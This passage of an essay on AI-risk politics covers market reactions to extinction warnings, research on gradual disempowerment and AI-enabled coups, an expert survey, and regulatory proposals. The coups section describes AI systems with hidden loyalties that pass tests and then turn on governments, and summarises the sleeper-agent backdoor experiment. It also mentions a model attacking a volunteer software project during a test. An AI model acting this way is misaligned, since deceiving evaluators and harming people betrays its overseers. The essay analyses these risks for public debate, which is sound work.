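Shares in chip sellers fell on Monday, 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The companies that buy the chips did better. Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon was down about 1.6%.

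Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, Google and Microsoft could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they had, but Nvidia would lose its orders. Luria also doubted that a slowdown would happen, because no laboratory had announced that it would stop training models.

These prices refute the crude version of the advertising claim, that any talk of doom lifts AI shares, but they are much weaker evidence against Seymour and Serazio. Within a week, investors heard both that AI might be extraordinarily powerful and that its makers might slow down. News of a possible slowdown would hurt Nvidia even if AI's potential power had impressed everyone. Investors were also worried that Monday because oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year American government bonds had reached 5%, and traders expected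 interest rates to go up.

Trading between Coxon's post on the Tuesday and the end of that week would be a cleaner test, because Amodei had not yet called for a slowdown. But the two companies at the centre of the story had no publicly traded shares at the time. A price for Anthropic's shares would show what investors would pay after the warnings, with no price from a world without the warnings to compare it to.

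Investment continued. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, raised another $5 billion over the same weekend. A sale that size usually takes more than a few days to arrange, so the warnings probably had little to do with it. At the end of October, the largest American spenders still had enormous building plans for the year, though they had committed to most of them before Coxon became known.

The longer record doesn't show that the warnings increased funding either. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction became common. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both, which is a simpler explanation.

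Comparing companies helps a little. Meta's leaders spent years dismissing fears of extinction, yet Meta is still among the biggest spenders on AI, so a company doesn't need to frighten people in order to invest heavily. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had no product and little to show investors beyond its aim of building safe superintelligence when they valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. That suggests belief in superintelligence attracts money, though investors might have backed Sutskever for his record, which includes helping to build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest.

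Researchers could isolate the warning's effect by showing investors the same business plan with and without a paragraph about extinction and asking how much they would invest. We would learn more from that experiment than from further argument about Hubinger's motives.

### Sincere warnings and their effects

Coxon anticipated the accusation, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." In an interview that The Bhutanese carried, he said that many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there "just for money" or hadn't thought about the stakes. He also pointed to public statements by the companies' chief executives. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

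There is good reason to believe that many of these people mean what they say. Wiener and Bostrom published their warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither company invented the fear, though both could still have used it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. Coxon resigned shortly before a share sale that was likely to make many of his colleagues rich.

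Someone who gives up money to warn people is probably not doing it for money. That answers the charge of cynicism, though Lennard and Seymour don't rely on that charge. It doesn't settle whether the warnings help sell AI, because an engineer's sincere fear can make a product look impressive and an executive's cynical performance can frighten customers away.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff are better evidence of how at least one company saw the effect of warnings about AI. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that considered such warnings good publicity would have had less reason to discourage them. But OpenAI may have wanted to leave them to its executives, who could choose their words.

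Serazio's own research also suggests that fear does not sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies advertised AI as a way to organise a book club or help a child write a fan letter. If fear sold subscriptions, at least a few of the advertisements would probably use it. The claim that extinction warnings work as advertising is therefore more plausible for investors, who can profit from a small chance of an enormous change, than for the public.

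Some critics use the warnings to argue against AI. In September, *Current Affairs* took the companies at their word and argued that a product shouldn't exist if its makers think it could wipe out humanity. Others think the argument over hype is itself a distraction. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who are also critical of the industry, worry that critics who dismiss doomerism as advertising will fail to understand what is going on. One of their examples is that the American government cancelled visas after AI tools flagged something the holders had said.

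## How existential-risk researchers treat concentrated power

Several researchers who take existential risk seriously now write about governments and companies no longer needing ordinary people, which brings them close to the critics of concentrated power. Rulers have usually had to offer people things such as schools, wages or votes because they depended on the public for work, taxes and soldiers. If AI supplied all three, rulers would have less reason to offer these things.

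### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. People influence economies, cultures and states on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

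For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to workers' pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, the money for those wages would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so good pay early on would not show that workers were safe.

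States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. AI could replace many of them and make protest easier to prevent. The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens.

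Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. If half of them strike for a year, it loses $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue. After automation it collects $200 billion, mostly from AI companies, and only $10 billion from workers. The same strike now costs it $5 billion, or 2.5%. The government could afford to treat people better than before, but they would have much less power to make it do so.

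Taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income would deal with poverty but could worsen this imbalance, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even without healthy human communities.

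In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in human extinction.

The comparison with oil states rests on disputed evidence. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people are also a difficulty for the argument, because they do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them for their votes. Elections can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, provided that soldiers and officials obey whoever wins.

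### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The research organisation Forethought published the paper in April 2025.

A coup normally needs many accomplices, and they can fail to cooperate fully. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted against the declaration within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

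A president who had replaced those soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him would not have had that problem. The leaders of an AI company could also build military systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves. These systems would pass the army's tests, then turn against the government after deployment. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models to themselves, which would make them better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anyone trying to stop them.

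Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models could be given hidden loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Inserting security flaws is very different from staging a coup, but the experiment shows that developers can plant a hidden instruction that is hard to train away.

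In this argument, unlike the one about loss of control, the danger comes from AI that obeys. Better methods for making AI follow its owner's wishes would help a plotter, unless the AI also refused illegal orders. The two dangers can also occur together. Someone who seizes power with an army of machines has to trust them, and has probably removed the people who could have stopped the machines if they disobeyed.

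DOGE's contract review, the drop in hiring at Chinese police forces after they bought facial recognition, and the Pentagon's refusal to let Anthropic restrict its models all resemble early steps in this account, though none was a coup. Replacing an army would take machines that can hold streets and buildings as well as write plans, and rival agencies with their own AI could resist. The argument is strongest as a warning that fewer people can refuse a leader who needs fewer people.

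### Decisive and accumulative risk

In most extinction stories, the machine takeover happens on a particular day, as a coup does. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive" for the usual view that a superintelligent system will cause an abrupt catastrophe. The alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

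Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch nearly everyone, and forged videos are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

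Invented numbers can illustrate the idea of accumulation. Suppose a long blackout becomes a disaster only if backup power fails, people ignore official instructions and neighbouring countries refuse to help. If each has an independent 10% chance, all three happen together once in 1,000 blackouts. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, all three happen together once in eight blackouts, making a blackout of the same severity 125 times as likely to become a disaster.

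Kasirzadeh says less than Kulveit and colleagues about why rulers need people. In the 2040 scenario, workers have lost their jobs, and companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a proper basic income. Constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak. But governments still need the public's trust and cooperation when the electricity fails, and by then AI has helped to destroy both. Automation could therefore remove a government's need for workers but not its need for consent.

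One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

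The accumulative view makes it harder to separate the two camps. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. On Kasirzadeh's account, some of the harms that worry Gebru could be early stages of what worries Hinton. This gives existential-risk researchers a reason to study surveillance and false information, because these might lead to collapse. Critics may not welcome that reason, since they would object to both even if neither led to anything worse.

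### Lovely's case from the left

According to Jon Wiener's (2026) summary in *AI*, a podcast episode for *The Nation*, the left-wing journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the real threat is that AI will replace human labour, not that it will destroy humanity. Lovely does think AI poses existential risks, so this is best read as a claim about which danger people should organise against.

In *Obsolete* (2026), Lovely takes seriously the common complaint on the left that AI is a boondoggle that wastes money while the climate gets worse. But he thinks people who stop there miss what the companies are attempting, and that only deliberate opposition can be relied on to stop them. In *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from the book, he proposes replacing the term "artificial general intelligence" with "the Obsoleting Machine", a machine that produces labour. He objects that the older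 term draws attention to whether a machine thinks like a human, which an employer doesn't need to know before replacing someone.

Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy and, as Jacobin observes, looks at it from above, whereas other recent books describe it from workers' point of view. This brings him close to Kulveit and colleagues, although they come from a different political tradition. Socialists have usually expected workers to win concessions because production stops without them. Screenwriters could shut down Hollywood in 2023, but a strike by workers who were no longer needed would not stop production. The complaint that employers use AI to threaten workers is about bargaining in an economy that still runs on human labour, while Lovely is concerned with what happens when AI can actually replace those workers.

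Fewer openings for young office workers are still only thin evidence that AI will lead to an economy without workers. But the argument depends on companies trying to build a machine that could replace workers and having some chance of succeeding, not on mass unemployment today. AI's recent record in programming makes that chance harder to dismiss.

### Would people let it happen?

People who saw their influence disappearing might fight to keep it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out most of this resistance. In their scenarios, he argues, technology advances and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The scenarios include many feedback loops that worsen the danger and none that limit it.

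Jedlička identifies several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is that people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. A prediction about AI could have the opposite effect if it frightened people into preventing the predicted outcome. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people's expectations of superhuman AI, perhaps before any such AI exists.

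Jedlička also expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or independence to them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He doubts that everyone would lose influence together, since the outcome might differ from place to place. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps a tighter hold on companies.

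The outcry after Jacob Coxon's resignation fits part of this account, since people were reacting to a system nobody had yet built. It is less clear that such reactions would be enough. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They also lived in an economy that needed workers and under a government that needed soldiers to put them down. History is good evidence that people would resist, but weak evidence of whether they could win after AI had replaced the workers and the soldiers.

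Resistance is most likely to work while people can still stop production or refuse orders, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. The best evidence from China so far suggests that facial recognition has reduced unrest without ending it. Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for years before a sudden revolt interrupted it. His criticism is weaker against the coup argument, because a coup could be over before a mass movement had formed.

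### What 272 experts thought

A survey can show how worried specialists are about concentrated power compared with other risks, though it can't settle which of these futures is likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study in which experts chose their top concerns, used the Delphi method. Participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

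For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as now, then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

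| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | above 5% |

Concentrated power ranked fourth of the 24 risks by severity, but the top four were nearly tied. Its 18% estimate had a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals fell by about eight points, to 9%, while the chance from concentrated power was still 11%. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means.

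The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, though about 79% were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who choose such work are probably more worried than others, and few of them have a tested record as forecasters. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the study, did not influence the results.

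The question also used a single category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so someone worried about a dictator and someone worried about billionaires could give the same answer. The catastrophic level, $100 billion, is also low, at less than half of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. The study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power is now common among specialists in AI risk, but it doesn't show that they fear the same thing as the critics.

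### Is today's world the baseline or the problem?

The accounts differ most in how they regard power as people hold it now.

| | Who ends up with the power? | How good is the present? | Must the loss be permanent to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of concentrated power | Mostly the states and companies that have it already | The present is the problem | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps no human at all | Institutions broadly serve people | Yes, to be existential |
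| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | One person or a small group | Democratic checks work and need protection | No, though AI could make it last |
| Kasirzadeh | Nobody, after a collapse | AI's social harms are already weakening it | Yes, to be existential |

Kulveit and colleagues call present-day economies and governments "fairly aligned" with what people want, but say in a footnote that they are not discussing whether these systems are just. Critics would reply that this is the main question. Robodebt's victims and the Kenyans who labelled violent text for OpenAI already had little influence over the institutions that governed their lives. Warning that "humans" may lose power implies that these people shared it with the owners of Google.

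Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America to show how a culture can flourish and yet be marginal. Indigenous artists have new tools and audiences, but their peoples have little influence in the states around them. This example helps the critics, because other people marginalized these peoples without AI. Many groups remember being disempowered, so for them it would not be a new kind of catastrophe.

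Requiring harms to be permanent widens the gap between these researchers and critics of concentrated power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as existential only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to get it back, so handing decisions to machines doesn't qualify if people can still take them back. Grey and Segerie similarly class AI surveillance that controls hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, a step below an existential one, because societies could eventually recover. Slavery in the Americas would not count as existential by this test either, because it ended, though only after more than three centuries. These researchers don't necessarily think such harms unimportant, but a ranking based on permanence will place them lower than their victims would.

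Critics therefore object that these scenarios treat power as a serious problem only when everyone might lose it forever, which delays addressing the injustice to people who lack it today. The objection applies best to Kulveit and colleagues. It applies less well to Kasirzadeh, who wants researchers to study how present harms build up, or to the work on coups, which is about people abusing existing institutions.

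Existential-risk researchers can reply that scale and irreversibility change what people must do, not only how much they should worry. Victims of past injustices have sometimes won redress, as Robodebt's did, but it came after the harm and required officials to obey a judge. If a government could act without such officials, a later inquiry might find the same wrongs and change nothing, so people would have to protect their means of redress before they needed them.

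This is a strong reason to act early, but a weak reason to give today's victims lower priority. People use courts, unions and elections to fight present injustice, and a future ruler would have to get around the same institutions. Australia recovered from Robodebt, but the loss was permanent for the person who died after the government demanded a false debt from them.

To test both views, suppose a state funded by taxes from AI companies paid everyone a good income, treated people politely and held elections, but no longer needed anyone to work, fight or run its offices. Someone counting present harms would find little wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would still be alarmed, because nobody could make the next government keep paying. A critic who cares about who decides as well as who suffers should be alarmed too.

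## What each side wants governments and the public to do

Even when they share a fear of unaccountable power, critics and existential-risk advocates ask lawmakers for different things. Critics mostly want to restrict how institutions use AI and to weaken the companies that sell it, while existential-risk advocates mostly want governments to supervise how companies train and release their most capable models.

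| | Critics of concentrated power | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What should governments restrict? | Particular uses, such as facial recognition by police | Training and releasing the most capable models |
| Who should check on the companies? | Regulators, courts, unions and affected communities | Specialist evaluators, backed by government |
| What else should change? | Antitrust action, liability for harm, limits on data centres | International agreement on the pace of development |

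### What the critics propose

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues at the AI Now Institute call for a "zero trust" policy towards AI companies. The term comes from computer security, where it means checking every device on a network instead of assuming that some are safe. Applied to AI, it means governments enforce existing laws, ban some uses outright and make companies show that their systems are safe. A ban is simpler to enforce than a standard, because an inspector can find out whether a shop uses facial recognition without knowing how accurate the system is. But a ban also stops uses that many people would want.

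Brennan and colleagues also want antitrust action, support for towns that resist data centres, and unions that bargain over AI as Hollywood's screenwriters did. Bargaining can cover details that no legislature has time for. But it mainly protects people who have a union, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to one.

The institute took this programme to a larger audience on 19 October 2026, according to *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, by AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers labour. The speakers included New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection and competition agency. Another speaker, the writer Naomi Klein, said in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that opposition to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch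 power". Her co-author Astra Taylor warns that the rush to build AI, much of it with borrowed money, could cause a crash like that of 2008. If it does, the two want to respond by demanding better public services.

Two weeks earlier, New York's city council had held a hearing on the dangers of AI. The local Democratic Socialists of America suggested that residents testify about police facial recognition, electricity bills and "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) complained that the council had given technology companies the spotlight. Yet the notice for the group's rally, New York City DSA's *Listen to New Yorkers, Not Billionaires* (2026), said that only Meta had sent someone without the threat of a subpoena. Companies eager to write the city's rules might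 have been more willing to attend, though they may prefer to lobby in private.

### What existential-risk advocates propose

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI later if it advanced faster than its developers could keep up with, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter.

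In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes that companies assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The government could block risky training, and a "speed limit" would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

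A company that took 120 days to build each model and started the next one immediately would finish about three a year. If it had to stop for 90 days after each model, it would finish about 1.7 a year, or about 2.7 with a 14-day stop. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working during the wait with help from its older model.

Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But over 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Critics could support the requirement for public buy-in even if they think superintelligence is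 a fantasy.

Each programme misses cases that matter to the other side. A ban on particular uses wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5 from attacking a volunteer software project during a test, since nobody had chosen to use it for that. Robodebt relied on simple division, so testing advanced models wouldn't have stopped it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Many people now suspect AI companies of seeking it for the same reason.

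On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several AI executives signed voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Timnit Gebru said in an interview that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She argued that executives describe faulty products as superintelligent and then lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held liable under existing law.

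The charge also comes from the right. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from the proposed rules. Gebru and Sacks agree about the companies' motives, but she wants courts to hold the companies responsible, while the administration wants the companies to keep moving fast enough to beat China. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

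Testing could protect big companies because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, and one with $40 million spends half. A licence could be worse for the smaller company, which might run out of money while it waited for approval. A leading company can also ask lawmakers to require whatever it already does. Karpf (2026) accuses Amodei of this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine.

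The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small developers. The law on catastrophic risks that California adopted in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Nvidia's shareholders, would not have triggered those duties. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

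Safety rules don't have to shut out newcomers if they exempt small companies. But existential-risk advocates have reason to dislike the exemption, because a small company might find a cheap way to build something dangerous. If lawmakers lower the threshold to cover that company, the rules will also apply to harmless challengers.

Gebru's preferred remedy, liability under existing law, avoids this problem because a company pays nothing unless it does harm. But no company can pay for a large enough disaster. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. Damages at that rate would bankrupt a company worth $2 trillion after about 150,000 deaths, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to prevent further deaths. This is a good argument for adding safety rules to liability, but not for replacing it.

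### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage, or include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than $1 billion, but it would not have met the bill's terms because it involved none of these causes.

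The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would need no licence, and the laboratory could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

People who fear catastrophe were among the bill's angriest opponents. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group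 Encode pointed out that it would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

The draft bill doesn't fit Stigler's kind of capture well. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would demand expensive licences, whereas cheap, lenient audits would help its rivals too. The bill is better evidence of another kind of capture, in which a company drafts rules too weak to restrain it and uses them to replace stronger ones. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that OpenAI's own proposal specified the override of state laws far more fully than the risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess them.

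Anthropic also had a less selfish reason to want a judge involved. The government had ordered it to suspend two models that June and had punished it for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Critics who want ICE to get a warrant can hardly object in principle to making the Commerce Department go to court, though they can still object to the one-sided instructions the court would receive.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, quotes these passages with approval. The passages directly contradict the idea that Anthropic wants regulation instead of liability.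 But an essay commits a company to much less than a bill does, and Amodei would let states go further only "in most areas".

### Who pays the evaluators?

Karpf's best objection is that evaluators working inside the laboratories would eventually apply for jobs there. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills at the next desk would earn a fifth as much. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Amodei compares the evaluators to officials who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those officials because the law requires it.

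Amodei now wants a legal requirement for AI companies too, which answers part of this. The rest depends on who picks and pays the evaluator. A 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and three other economists in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much that matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

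Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive, so the effect might be smaller in AI. Still, lawmakers could copy the design by charging AI companies a fee and letting a public body assign the evaluators. This should appeal to both sides, since it would make safety tests more reliable and give the companies less control over them.

### Where the programmes conflict

The two sides disagree over open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, so a government that wants to stop dangerous releases has to act before publication. In practice, some developers would need permission to publish. Critics of concentrated power fear that this would leave everyone renting models from a few companies.

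The alliances are not clear-cut. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories of a letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but Willison notes that it says it has never advocated a ban. Scott (2026) distrusts both this letter and "Pacing the Frontier" in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. He thinks the first would spread AI through every institution, while the second could leave a few companies to define AI's dangers.

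Compute raises a similar problem. A government can't verify that laboratories have slowed down unless it knows who owns large numbers of chips and roughly what they are doing with them. That knowledge would also help it decide who may train a model. Someone who thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic unfairly has reason to hesitate before giving the same government a register of the world's chips.

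The critics seldom mention that their plan to limit data centres would help the companies that already own them. If towns and states stopped new construction, those companies would face less competition and could charge more for using their data centres. The limits would still spare residents the noise and the power lines, and might slow AI, but they would work against the critics' antitrust aims unless governments also regulated what the owners charge.

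Antitrust conflicts more directly with a slowdown. Competitors who agree to produce less are normally forming an illegal cartel, so laboratories that agreed to delay their models would probably need the government's permission. More competitors would also make an agreement harder to keep. If each laboratory has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three laboratories and 35% with ten. A critic can answer that the government should order the slowdown, which would make the number of companies matter less.

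### Campaigns that both sides can join

Days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and war, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group calls for strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and also prevent future harm. It wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. Its director, Evan Greer, said that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". These demands come close to a programme both sides could share, though the statement doesn't cover what should happen when an open model is the danger.

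*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has even broader support. Its backers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, told a related meeting that the country should "end the AI arms race", according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened to oppose politicians who wouldn't commit to safety rules.

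These groups have many potential supporters. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and people who want a slowdown may be thinking of their jobs, their children or extinction. A coalition can win votes without deciding which of these concerns to address, but it will have to decide when it drafts a law.

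On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

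The lawsuit uses existing law, the tool critics prefer, to ask for something that only the more extreme existential-risk advocates have demanded. It also uses warnings that many critics consider advertising as evidence against the companies. It will be hard to win, because private plaintiffs in California generally have to show that an unfair practice has cost them money or property, and the main harm hasn't happened. A judge may also think that legislators should decide a question this large.

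### A citizens' assembly for AI

In most of these plans, officials, judges or experts would decide how fast AI should develop. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want ordinary people to decide. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

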